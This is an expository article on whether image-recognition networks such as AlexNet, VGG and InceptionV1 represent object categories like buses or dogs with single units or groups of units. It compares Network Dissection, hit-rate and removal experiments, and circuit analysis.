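# How consistently neural networks represent object categories, within one network and across networks

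## What it means for a network to represent a category

An image-recognition network is a program that learns from a large collection of labelled photographs to name what a picture contains. Given a photo of a street, it may output the label "bus". Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the labels are mostly right, so whatever distinguishes a bus from a truck is stored in those weights rather than in a rule that someone wrote. For more than a decade, researchers have asked whether one thing inside such a network stands for "bus" or many things do, and whether the same thing appears when they retrain the network or build a different one. They disagree partly about what counts as one thing.

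### Units, layers and training runs

These networks are made of layers. The first layer takes in the pixels, each later layer takes in the output of the one before it, and the last gives a score for every category. Each layer consists of units, and each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the unit's activation.

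"Unit" here means one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer. A unit in a convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so it produces a grid of activations, called an activation map, with high values wherever its pattern occurs. A unit in a fully connected layer produces one number per image. AlexNet, a 2012 network that much of the early work relies on, has both kinds. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) uses a version whose fifth convolutional layer (conv5) has 256 units, each with a 13 × 13 map, and whose fully connected layer fc6 has 4,096 units.

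A training run is one training of a network from one set of random starting weights. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained a slightly modified AlexNet on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, in four runs that differed only in their starting weights. The four networks ranked the right label first on 58.65 to 58.84 percent of the test photographs. This nearly equal accuracy doesn't show whether the networks represent the categories in the same way internally.

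The phrase "object detector" has two senses in this literature. In most of computer vision, it means a network, such as Faster R-CNN or YOLO, trained to draw a labeled box around each object in an image. Zhou and colleagues used it for single units in a network trained only to classify scenes (bedroom, street, art gallery) that respond to objects such as lamps or people, even though the network was never given object labels. Here, *detection network* refers to the first sense and *detector unit* to the second. A detection network may or may not contain detector units.

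### Four readings of "a single representation"

On the strictest reading, a network has a single internal representation of buses if exactly one unit is active when a bus is present and inactive otherwise. Buses that fail to activate the unit, dogs or lamps that activate it, and a second unit that responds to buses just as well all count against this claim. Zhou and colleagues already reported several units for some categories. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, found that most concepts need several units to encode them, and that a single unit often helps encode several concepts.

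That result suggests looking at combinations of units. A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer, say 0.7 times unit 12 plus 0.5 times unit 80 minus 0.3 times unit 201, treated as one feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines the term this way. A single unit is then the special case in which every other unit has zero weight. Fong and Vedaldi fitted one set of weights per concept over all the units of a layer. They also tried a sparse version, which *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses as a baseline, with 16 non-zero weights. The clearest evidence against one direction per category would be a category for which no single set of weights works. For example, one set might pick out buses from the front and a quite different set buses from the side, while every compromise between them does badly on both. A fitted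 direction also has to work on images that weren't used to fit it, since it is easy to fit a handful of examples with hundreds of adjustable weights.

The individual units of a layer can match more concepts than random directions in that layer do. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) took the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on scenes and replaced them with 256 random mixtures of those units (mathematically, a random rotation $Q$ of the layer). This destroys no information, because the next layer can undo the rotation exactly by applying $Q^T$. However, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent. The experiment compared units with random mixtures and not with fitted ones, so it doesn't show that the best direction for "bus" coincides with a unit.

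"One subspace" is a still weaker claim. A subspace is everything that can be expressed by combining a small set of directions. Li and colleagues imagine one network that spans a subspace of human faces with six units and another that spans the same subspace with five. The units can't be paired one-to-one, because one of the six is always left over, but both groups carry the same information. A response in one group that no weighted sum of the other group's responses reproduces would be evidence against the claim. The claim gets weaker as the subspace gets larger, and the whole layer is itself a subspace, so the claim means little unless the number of dimensions is stated.

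These three readings are nested. If a single unit represents buses, then so does a direction, and so does a one-dimensional subspace. Evidence against a single unit doesn't rule out the other two. Each reading concerns one network, but it can be extended to several by asking whether the unit, direction or subspace recurs across them.

The loosest reading requires only that different networks respond alike to the same images, without reference to particular parts. To check it, a researcher records in a table how similar a layer's responses are for every pair of images, does the same for a second network, and compares the two tables. The tables agree if, for example, both networks' responses to two bus photos are similar to each other and unlike their responses to dog photos. Uncorrelated tables would seem to refute the claim.

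Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show that such tables can mislead in both directions. For a network with one hidden layer (a single layer between input and output) the table is a sum with one term per unit,

$$H^\top H = \sum_j v_j v_j^\top,$$

where $v_j$ lists the activations of unit $j$ on all the images. Now add a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. The network's output stays the same on every possible input, but the table gains a term. By adding, duplicating and rescaling units, they obtained networks that compute exactly the same function and have nearly uncorrelated tables. They also show networks that compute different functions and have highly correlated ones. The demonstration starts from networks with two hidden units that solve a toy logic problem, and they prove that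 under certain conditions the ambiguity disappears if one picks, among equivalent networks, the one with the smallest weights. How badly this affects large vision networks after ordinary training is therefore an open matter. But a high or low correlation between two tables is weaker evidence than it looks, about buses or anything else.

### Finding out what a unit responds to

The simplest method is to run many images through the network and look at the ones that activate a unit most. Zhou and colleagues showed online workers the top 60 images for each unit, cropped to the region that drove the activation, and asked them to name the common theme and mark the exceptions. The unit's precision is the share of images that fit the theme. For example, if 50 of the 60 images show lamps, the precision is 0.83. Zhou and colleagues used 0.75 as the threshold for calling a unit interpretable.

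Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argue that precision gives a misleadingly high estimate of selectivity. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 photographs per category, so a perfect score of 60 lamps in the top 60 images leaves out some 1,240 other lamps and every non-lamp that activates the unit slightly less. Gale and colleagues ran AlexNet on the 721,536 training images that it classified correctly and measured hit rates (the share of a category's images that activate a unit above a threshold) and false-alarm rates (the share of all other images that do). The most selective units had a low hit rate, a high false-alarm rate or both. This seems a good argument against calling them "detectors" in the everyday sense, but a less good one against the weaker claim that a unit responds to some lamps and helps the network to recognize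 them, because a unit tuned to one type of lamp would score badly on lamps in general.

Another weakness of top images is that they don't separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely appears alongside the cause, as *Feature Visualization* (2017) points out. If most photos of buses show asphalt, buses could fill the top 60 images for a unit that responds to asphalt.

Bau and colleagues automated the inspection by measuring how much a unit's active region overlaps with regions that people had outlined and labelled. Their measure, intersection over union (IoU), is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a unit's active region covers 40 pixels, a bus covers 60, and they share 20. Together they cover 40 + 60 − 20 = 80 pixels, subtracting 20 so that the shared pixels aren't counted twice, and the IoU is 20/80 = 0.25. Identical regions score 1, and regions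 that don't overlap score 0.

The full procedure sets a threshold for each unit so that only 0.5 percent of its activations, over all positions in all images, exceed it. It enlarges the activation map to the size of the image, keeps the region above the threshold, and sums intersections and unions over the whole data set:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

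Here $M_k(x)$ is the active region of unit $k$ in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$. Bau and colleagues scored every unit against 1,197 concepts and called a unit a detector for its best-scoring concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04.

That threshold is low. Regions of 40 and 60 pixels meet it if they share just four pixels (4/96 ≈ 0.042). *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that Bau and colleagues give no reason for the number. It may be low partly because the active region covers only 0.5 percent of all positions. For a concept that fills 5 percent of the picture area, the score therefore cannot exceed about 0.1, even if every active pixel falls on the object. Bau and colleagues also note that other thresholds change the number of detector units but not the ranking of networks. That supports using the method to compare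 networks, but it does little to show whether a particular unit deserves the label "bus". When Bau and colleagues asked people to judge the labels for conv5, the raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 percent of those written by humans.

Overlap can also have problems that no threshold would fix. A unit that responds consistently to something will still score badly if that thing is not on the list of concepts. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* also objects that a good overlap does not establish that the network uses the unit to recognize the object. Testing that requires removing the unit and seeing what changes.

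Feature visualization generates an image instead of using photographs. The researcher starts from random noise, computes how each pixel should change to raise the unit's activation, changes the image a little in that direction and repeats. The researcher also constrains the image to keep it from becoming high-frequency noise. Olah and colleagues value the method because it establishes a causal link, since everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation.

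An image synthesized to activate a unit may show only part of what the unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose synthesized image looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Optimizing for several images that differed from one another produced some without eyes, but all had fur texture. The photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

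In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic doubt about feature visualization, which synthesizes an image to maximize a unit's activation. They built a small circuit into a network so that a unit that responds to feathers in real photographs yields a visualization of a donut. This lowered the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Because such a circuit would not be expected in an unmodified network, they also tested one, Inception-V1, using its output units, whose classes are known. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the synthesized image for a class produced activations no more like those of real photos of that class than photos of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Their explanation is that the method finds the maximum of a function, from which very little can be inferred about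 the function's values elsewhere. They recommend using the method for exploration, alongside real images, and not for confirming a hypothesis.

### Comparing units between training runs

All these methods examine one unit in one network. To ask whether a bus unit recurs, one has to know which unit in the second network to look at, and its number is no guide. Suppose unit 7 in some layer responds to buses and unit 12 to lamps. Swap the two, together with their incoming weights, and reconnect the next layer so that it reads each from its new place. The network computes exactly what it did before, and unit 12 is now the bus unit. In symbols, if a layer computes $z_{\ell+1} = \sigma(W_\ell z_\ell + b_\ell)$ and $P$ is a matrix that reorders units, then the replacements

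$$W_\ell' = P W_\ell, \qquad b_\ell' = P b_\ell, \qquad W_{\ell+1}' = W_{\ell+1} P^\top$$

leave the output unchanged for every input. This works because the fixed function $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately, so it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it. (A general rotation would not pass through $\sigma$ in this way, which is one plausible reason why units turned out to be special in the rotation experiment.)

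The units in a layer of $d$ units can be arranged in $d!$ equivalent orders, and the number for a whole network is the product of the numbers for its layers (*Model Merging*, 2026). *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the total for ResNet-50, a common image classifier, at about $10^{55109}$, and notes that only the random seed determines which of these arrangements a training run reaches. Unit 7 in one run therefore has no more in common with unit 7 in another run than with any other unit in that layer.

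So one has to search for the counterpart, and the usual criterion is Pearson correlation. Show both networks the same images, record the activation $x_i$ of one unit and $y_i$ of the other on each image $i$, and compute

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. The result is 1 if the two rise and fall in strict proportion, 0 if there is no linear relation and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. Li and colleagues chose it because it ignores scale: a unit whose activations are all ten times larger still correlates perfectly with its counterpart. For convolutional layers they computed it over positions as well as images.

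Two units can be highly correlated even if they respond to different things. Suppose one unit has activations 0, 1, 5 and 6 on images of a dog, a lamp, a truck and a bus, and another has activations 1, 0, 2 and 5. Their correlation is $16/\sqrt{26 \times 14} \approx 0.84$, although the first unit hardly separates the truck from the bus and the second separates them clearly. Olah and colleagues make the same point with a unit for fur texture and a unit for dog bodies, which would correlate strongly over ordinary photographs because dogs have fur. Telling these units apart requires images that show fur or a dog's body but not both, such as a fur coat or a shaved dog.

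## Many units for one category in scene and object classifiers

Looking for the counterpart of a bus unit in a second network only makes sense if the first network has a bus unit. Much of the evidence on whether networks have such units comes from papers published between 2014 and 2020, and the classifiers they studied are now old: AlexNet (2012), VGG-16 and GoogLeNet (2014), and ResNet (2015). Many later vision models have a quite different architecture. But researchers examined these older networks unit by unit, and they reached opposite conclusions about whether the units should be called "object detectors".

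### One architecture, trained on scenes and on objects

Zhou and colleagues compared two networks that share the AlexNet architecture. ImageNet-CNN learned object categories from ImageNet and ranked the right label first for 57.4 percent of test images. Places-CNN learned from 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories and got 50.0 percent right. Each network started from random weights and trained only on its own data set.

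They were interested in scenes because scenes have more obvious parts than faces do. It is unclear what parts a face recognizer should represent internally. Eyes, nose and mouth have names, but dividing a face some other way might work equally well. A bedroom contains a bed, a lamp and a side table, which can be arranged in many ways, and other kinds of room contain lamps too. So if a network trained only with labels like "bedroom" develops units for beds and lamps, there is little doubt about what kind of representation it has learned.

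They first checked that objects matter to Places-CNN's output. They took images in which people had outlined every object and deleted one object at a time until the network got the scene wrong. At each step they deleted the object whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene. What remained was roughly the minimum the network needs to recognize the scene. The bed remained in 87 percent of bedroom images, a wall in 28 percent and a window in 21 percent. A bookcase remained in 96 percent of bookstore images, and paintings remained in 81 percent of art gallery images.

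Zhou and colleagues next measured which part of an image drives each unit. They focused on pool5, which follows conv5 and keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood of conv5's maps, so it has the same 256 units. Given the architecture, a pool5 unit could respond to a region up to 195 pixels wide. To find the region that matters in practice, they took the images that activated a unit most, replaced a patch of 11 × 11 pixels with random values, and moved the patch across each image three pixels at a time, producing about 5,000 altered copies per image. A large change in activation showed that the pixels under the patch mattered. They centred the maps of these changes on the unit's strongest response and averaged them. The measured regions were about 72 pixels wide in Places-CNN and 70 in ImageNet-CNN, a little over a third of the theoretical width.

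Online workers viewed a unit's top 60 images, cropped using these regions, and named their common theme in their own words. They also assigned the theme to one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours through textures, surfaces and object parts to objects and whole scenes. To catch careless workers, each set included three images with strongly negative scores for the unit, and a worker could submit the form only after marking them as exceptions. Around 60 percent of the units in each layer met the 75 percent precision threshold. In both networks, the early layers had more units for colours and simple elements, and the late layers had more for objects and scenes. Places-CNN had more object units than ImageNet-CNN, even though only ImageNet-CNN had learned from object labels.

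### Fifteen units for buildings

Zhou and colleagues counted 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps in pool5 of Places-CNN. Units for the same object differed in what they responded to. Each lamp unit responded to a particular type of lamp, and the people units responded to people of different sizes or people doing different things. ImageNet-CNN had 15 units for dogs and several more for parts of dogs, such as legs.

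These results already show that buildings, people, lamps and dogs don't each have a single representation in these networks, if that means exactly one unit per category. They don't show how later layers join the units for different views of one object. Researchers have since traced this in the weights of InceptionV1.

In Places-CNN's pool5 layer, 115 of the 256 units detected no object. Zhou and colleagues suggested that training may have been incomplete, or that these units may form a complementary representation based on textures or parts. They said they couldn't rule out other representations working alongside the object units.

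The number of units for an object, such as 15 for buildings and six for lamps, correlates more strongly with how useful the object is for telling scenes apart than with how often it appears. A wall, for example, is in nearly every indoor photograph, so it hardly helps to distinguish a bedroom from a kitchen, while a bed helps a lot. In the SUN database, which has 8,220 photographs from the same 205 scene categories with every object outlined, the correlation between an object's frequency and its number of units was 0.54. To measure usefulness, Zhou and colleagues tested how well each object on its own predicts the scene, then counted the scene categories for which it was the most informative object. The correlation between this count and the number of units was 0.84. Based on the squared correlations, usefulness alone accounts for about 71 percent of the variation in the number of units,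 and frequency alone for about 29 percent.

These correlations across objects in one network can't cleanly separate the two causes, because frequent objects may also tend to be useful. Better evidence comes from retraining a network on a new task and tracking its units. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on scenes. In conv5, 139 of the 256 units kept their concept. Among the others, one dog unit became a horse unit and another became a cow unit, which fits the new task because its scene categories include pastures and corrals. When the training went from scenes to ImageNet, which has many dog breeds, several units became dog units. The number of units for a category therefore seems to depend heavily on what the network has to tell apart, and there is no reason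 to expect the same number of dog units in every network.

### How many units a category needs

The number of units needed to recognize a bus can differ from the number that respond to buses. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, examined how many units are needed in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Their test data were objects from 20 categories, cropped from photographs along hand-drawn boxes. For each object, they recorded the largest activation of each of the 256 units.

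They began by looking for "grandmother cells", a term from neuroscience for hypothetical neurons that respond to one's grandmother and to nothing else. By their definition, a grandmother cell for cats responds strongly to all cats and only to cats. The images that activate a unit most can't establish this, so they ranked every object by the unit's activation and computed average precision, which is high only if the cats rank above everything else. A few categories, including bicycles, people, cars and cats, had units that came close. For most categories, even the best units stopped being precise well before they had covered half or so of the examples.

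Agrawal and colleagues then counted units. For each category they fitted a linear classifier, which is a weighted sum of the 256 activations with a cut-off, and ranked the units by the size of their weights. They refitted the classifier with only the top unit, then the top two, three, five, ten and so on, and noted when it reached 50 and 90 percent of the performance it had with all 256. The results for some of the categories were:

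| Category | Units for 50% of full performance | Units for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bus | 10 | 40 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

These numbers are best read as upper limits, because the units with the largest weights in a joint fit may not form the best small set, and a more thorough search might find smaller ones. The researchers also added the classifier themselves, and it may not use the units the way the network's own next layer does. Still, these caveats don't easily explain the gap between the two columns, where one unit gets halfway to recognizing people and the rest of the way takes a dozen more.

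Agrawal and colleagues also compared the 50 most important units for each category and found little overlap, although related categories were more likely to share units. Two random lists of 50 out of 256 units would share about a fifth of their entries. So this layer seems to represent a category with a few dozen units of unequal weight, where one or two sometimes account for much of the representation. In the terms introduced earlier, this would be one direction.

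### Scoring every unit automatically

Both papers studied AlexNet, and online workers had to look at every unit that Zhou and colleagues labelled. Network Dissection, the IoU procedure described earlier, let researchers compare many networks. Its reference images are labelled for 584 kinds of object, and also for parts, materials, colours, scenes and textures. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, and the others mark individual pixels. When a unit passed the 0.04 threshold for several concepts, Bau and colleagues kept only the best match. Their main measure for a layer is the number of distinct concepts matched by at least one unit. Fifteen building units therefore count once, and the duplication is visible only in the total number of detector units.

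ResNet scored highest on this measure, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and networks trained on scenes scored higher than those trained on ImageNet. The 2017 follow-up by Zhou and colleagues placed DenseNet just behind ResNet. Both networks had units for buses and airplanes with an IoU above 0.25, far above the threshold. The ranking partly reflects how many units each network has in its last convolutional layer, and VGG scored highest per unit. Widening AlexNet's conv5 layer from 256 to 768 units and removing its fully connected layers increased the number of distinct concepts and the number of detector units. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of distinct concepts.

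The follow-up also showed units for the same object side by side. The appearance of the objects that activated them varied, both within one network and between networks. For example, networks with different architectures may each have a bus unit, but those units may respond to buses that look different.

Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet on scenes three more times from different random weights. All three runs had nearly the same accuracy and similar numbers of distinct concepts and detector units. Two runs could have equal totals but quite different detectors, so this is limited evidence of consistency. Testing whether the same detectors recur requires pairing units between runs, as Li and colleagues did with their four networks.

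Other changes to training had larger effects. Without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, AlexNet had fewer object detectors and more texture detectors. Batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activations during training, significantly reduced the number of concepts with a matching unit, although accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 percent. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling lets a layer's representation rotate easily during training, so that concepts are spread across several units.

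That guess draws on their rotation test, in which replacing the units of conv5 with random mixtures removed 80 percent of the matched concepts. The result is evidence against an earlier claim that random mixtures of units are just as interpretable as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues also rotated the layer by degrees, and the more they rotated it, the fewer concepts matched. The follow-up repeated the full rotation ten times on a scene network and ten times on an ImageNet network and found a drop in both. It also retrained the layers above a rotated layer from scratch, and these reached 51.7 percent accuracy, against 51.9 percent above an unrotated one. So the rotated layer is about as useful to the rest of the network, and a network doesn't need concept-aligned units to classify well, even though ordinary training produces some.

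### The airplane unit and the removal experiments

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a revised version of the method to a VGG-16 trained on 365 scene categories. They defined a unit's active region as the top 1 percent of positions instead of the top 0.5 percent, and took the outlines from another neural network instead of from people. They tested the 512 units of conv5_3, the last convolutional layer, against 1,825 concepts, and found matches for 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and eight colours. Many concepts, including airplanes, matched more than one unit.

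Bau and colleagues' main example is unit 150, one of these airplane units. The training labels included airfield, hangar and runway, but no label for airplanes, and many photographs in those categories don't show one. The unit's active region still overlapped with airplanes at an IoU of 9.0 percent. That is low compared with 100 percent, but the network that drew the outlines has a mean IoU of only 23.4 percent on objects itself. Bau and colleagues then used the unit as an airplane classifier on ImageNet, a different collection of photographs in which two of the 1,000 categories are airplanes. They set a single threshold on the unit's peak activation and got a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplanes above the threshold and the share of other images below it, so guessing gives 50 percent.

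None of this shows that the network uses the unit. To test that, Bau and colleagues set units' outputs to zero, changing nothing else, and measured how well the network could still tell one scene category from all the others. For ski resorts, the four units whose removal lowered accuracy most had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four lowered balanced accuracy from 81.4 to 64.0 percent. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5 percent, close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 categories fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent. When they instead kept those 20 and removed the other 492, balanced accuracy for ski resorts was still 77.7 percent, but accuracy over all categories fell to 2.1 percent.

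The pattern held across the 365 categories. On average, removing a category's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that category to 53.0 percent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues chose the units on training images and measured accuracy on separate ones, so the result doesn't come from selecting units that happened to matter for the test set. They also found that units important to many categories matched human concepts better than units important to one or none.

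This is strong evidence that a scene category depends on a small group of units in this layer. It is weaker evidence about object categories, because the scores are for scenes. The network has no output for airplanes, so the scores don't measure whether removing unit 150 makes it worse at recognizing them.

In the same paper, Bau and colleagues ran a test on objects, using a network that generates pictures of churches instead of labelling photographs. They ranked the units of one layer by their IoU with trees and switched off the top 20. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3 percent, other objects such as buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. These units clearly contribute to trees, but almost half of the tree area remained without them, so even 20 units don't account for the whole category.

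### Counting hits and false alarms

Gale and colleagues studied units of the same kind and concluded that image classifiers do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They based this conclusion mostly on how the units respond to images other than those that activate them most strongly.

Of the 60 images that most activated unit 1199 in layer fc6 of AlexNet, 59 were monarch butterflies, so its precision is 0.98, far above the 0.75 criterion. But those 59 were only 5 percent of the 1,241 monarch images that Gale and colleagues used. Another 72 didn't activate the unit at all, and the rest were spread over the whole range in between. Lowering the activation threshold would include more monarchs, but also more images from other categories. In the three layers that Gale and colleagues sampled, no unit ranked more than 8 percent of a category's images above every image from the other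 categories, whereas a unit of the strictest kind would rank all of them there. Some units in small recurrent networks trained to recall lists of words do meet that standard for individual letters or words.

They also show how much depends on the choice of measure. One that other researchers had used compares the mean activation $\mu_A$ on a category with the mean activation $\mu_{\neg A}$ on everything else:

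$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}.$$

In layer fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested scored above 0.9 on this measure, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The formula gives a perfect score of 1 to a unit that is active on a single photograph of a category and on nothing else, though people would not normally call such a unit a detector. It can also give one unit high scores for two categories. Unit 0 in fc7 scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, while the most common category among its top images was orangutans.

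Synthesized images also provided little evidence that hidden units are object detectors. Gale and colleagues showed people images optimized to activate individual units. At least 80 percent of viewers saw an object in the images for fewer than 5 percent of the units in conv5 and fc6, compared with 59 percent of the output units.

They combined hits and false alarms into informedness, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Their best unit, again for monarchs, scored 0.91. Yet they report that more than 99 percent of the images above its best threshold were not monarchs.

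That sounds contradictory, but it mostly follows from how rare monarchs are. A score of 0.91 means that at most 9 percent of the other images pass the threshold. There were about 720,000 other images, and 9 percent of them is about 65,000. Even if all 1,241 monarchs pass too, they make up only about 2 percent of what does. (By this arithmetic the share of other images can't be above roughly 98 percent, so one of the published figures seems to be slightly off. The conclusion is the same either way.)

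The airplane unit has the same problem. Its balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent is an informedness of 2 × 0.856 − 1 ≈ 0.71, which is lower than that of the best monarch unit. If 85.6 percent of airplanes and 14.4 percent of other images exceed the threshold, and two of the 1,000 categories are airplanes, then only about 1.2 percent of the images above the threshold are airplanes. The airplane unit, which Bau and colleagues present as a detector, therefore behaves in much the same way as the monarch unit, which Gale and colleagues present as a failure.

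Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of denominator. Unit 150 would be useless as the only airplane detector, since about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false, but it could be quite useful as one of 512 inputs. On the same assumption, a response above the threshold multiplies the odds of an airplane by 85.6/14.4, or about six. Three such responses from units with independent errors would multiply the odds by about 200. Real units surely don't make independent errors, but this is roughly why a few dozen mediocre units can do what Agrawal and colleagues found.

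### Buses in GoogLeNet

Gale and colleagues also tested units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus". Their tables list 25 such units in one layer of a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, 17 in the same layer of a GoogLeNet trained on scenes, and seven in a VGG-16 trained on scenes. The test images were 100 from each ImageNet category. Three categories are kinds of bus (school bus, trolleybus and minibus), so 300 of the 100,000 images showed buses. Results for some of the units were:

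| Network and training data | Unit | IoU | Bus images with activation above zero | Other images with activation above zero | Buses in the top 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 494 | 0.11 | 99.0% | 82.4% | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 828 | 0.10 | 100.0% | 72.6% | 45 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 824 | 0.17 | 100.0% | 91.4% | 27 |
| VGG-16, scenes | 20 | 0.15 | 99.0% | 49.1% | 53 |

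In the table, unit 828 has an activation above zero on 100 percent of bus images and 72.6 percent of other images. These figures would be misleading as hit and false-alarm rates because they count any response, however faint. Nobody proposed zero as the threshold for detecting a bus, and Network Dissection uses a far stricter one. The unit's mean activations differ much more, at 109.4 on buses and 17.6 on everything else. Buses make up 45 of its top 100 images, which is below the 0.75 bar but 150 times what chance would give, since only 0.3 percent of the test images are buses.

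Unit 828 isn't a detector in the everyday sense either, because only 45 of its top 100 images show buses, and those are just 15 percent of all the buses. Unit 494 has the highest IoU of the 25 bus units in its network, yet none of its top 100 images shows a bus. A plausible reason is that the IoU comes from a different collection of images, in which whatever activates this unit most strongly may be rare. For 20 of the 49 units in the three networks, even the four example pictures on the Network Dissection website contained no bus.

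A unit like this can pass as a detector partly because an IoU of 0.04 requires very little overlap. Suppose buses cover 1 percent of the total image area. The unit's active region covers 0.5 percent by construction. If the two share 0.058 percent of the area, the IoU is 0.058/(1 + 0.5 − 0.058) ≈ 0.04, and the unit passes, even though about 88 percent of its active region lies on things other than buses and 94 percent of the bus area is left uncovered. The top images show only the extreme end of the unit's range, so a unit with a mild preference for buses could pass either test.

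The unit in the example still has a mild preference for buses, which cover about 12 percent of its region, compared with 1 percent of a region placed at random. The rotation test is also evidence against the threshold being so low that anything would pass, since most of the matched concepts disappeared when random mixtures replaced the units.

### One category, one unit?

For scene categories, the removal experiments are good evidence against a different objection, that the match between units and objects is a coincidence that plays no part in the network's output. They don't show that a unit is selective, because removing a unit that responds to snow, white sand and bedsheets would still damage the recognition of ski resorts. Gale and colleagues accept a version of the removal result. They cite a 2018 study in which removing the most selective units tended to impair recognition of the corresponding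 object categories more than others, and they take this as a sign that the units respond to unknown features weakly correlated with the category. They also cite another 2018 study in which the units with the highest selectivity scores, by the formula above, weren't especially important to the network.

Both sides reject the claim that each category has one unit, but for different reasons. By the criteria of Zhou, Bau and their colleagues, a category often has many detector units, such as 15 for buildings in AlexNet and 25 for buses in GoogLeNet. Gale and colleagues suggest that a detector should respond strongly to most images of its category, and that most of the images that activate it strongly should belong to that category. They found no hidden unit that they would call a detector.

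Part of the dispute can't be settled by experiment, because Gale and colleagues say that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is a question of terminology. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* still objected to the 0.04 threshold in 2023. It would be more useful to remove all 25 bus units from the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet and test whether its accuracy falls on buses but not on trucks. Bau and colleagues removed units from VGG-16 but measured the effect on scene classification, and Gale and colleagues removed no units.

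## How InceptionV1 builds its dog-head and car detectors

A network with six lamp units or 15 dog units must combine them in later layers to produce one answer. Olah and colleagues traced how InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) does this for dogs and cars by examining the weights between its layers. Most of these layers are named mixed3a through mixed5b, and 4e:55 means unit 55 of layer mixed4e.

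The connection between two convolutional units is a grid of weights, for example 5 × 5, with one weight for each position of the earlier unit's pattern relative to the later unit. A positive weight at the top of the grid means that the earlier unit's pattern raises the later unit's activation when it appears above the centre, and a negative weight there means that the pattern lowers it. Interpreting these weights requires knowing what both units respond to. Olah and colleagues call a group of units, together with the weights between them, a circuit. Their grids are approximate for the many connections in InceptionV1 that run through an intermediate step with fewer channels. For these, they multiply together the weights on either side of the step, which ignores the function in between that sets negative totals to zero.

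### Left-facing and right-facing dog heads

Some of InceptionV1's many units for dogs and parts of dogs form a circuit that spans four layers. Three of those layers contain two parallel pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, whose units mirror each other. Some of these units respond to a head and neck together, but only if the head is on the correct side of the neck.

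At each step the two pathways also inhibit each other, so evidence for a left-facing head lowers the activation of the right-facing units, and vice versa. Both pathways finally feed into units that respond to heads facing either way. The positive weights from the left-facing and right-facing units extend from the centre of the grid in different directions, so that the snouts of both kinds of head converge on the same point.

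A simplified version with made-up numbers shows what the inhibition adds. Let $L$ and $R$ be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at some position, and let the final unit compute

$$D = \max(0, L - R) + \max(0, R - L).$$

A clear left-facing head with $L = 5$ and $R = 1$ gives $D = 4$. A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts with $L = 3$ and $R = 3$ gives $D = 0$. A unit that added $L$ and $R$ would output 6 in both cases. The real inhibition may be less complete than this, but Olah and colleagues note that the circuit behaves somewhat like an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

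They were surprised that training had found this solution, because a unit could more easily respond equally to heads facing left and right by ignoring where the eyes, fur and snout are. They add that the parts of a head also influence the later units through more direct routes, so the two pathways aren't the whole mechanism.

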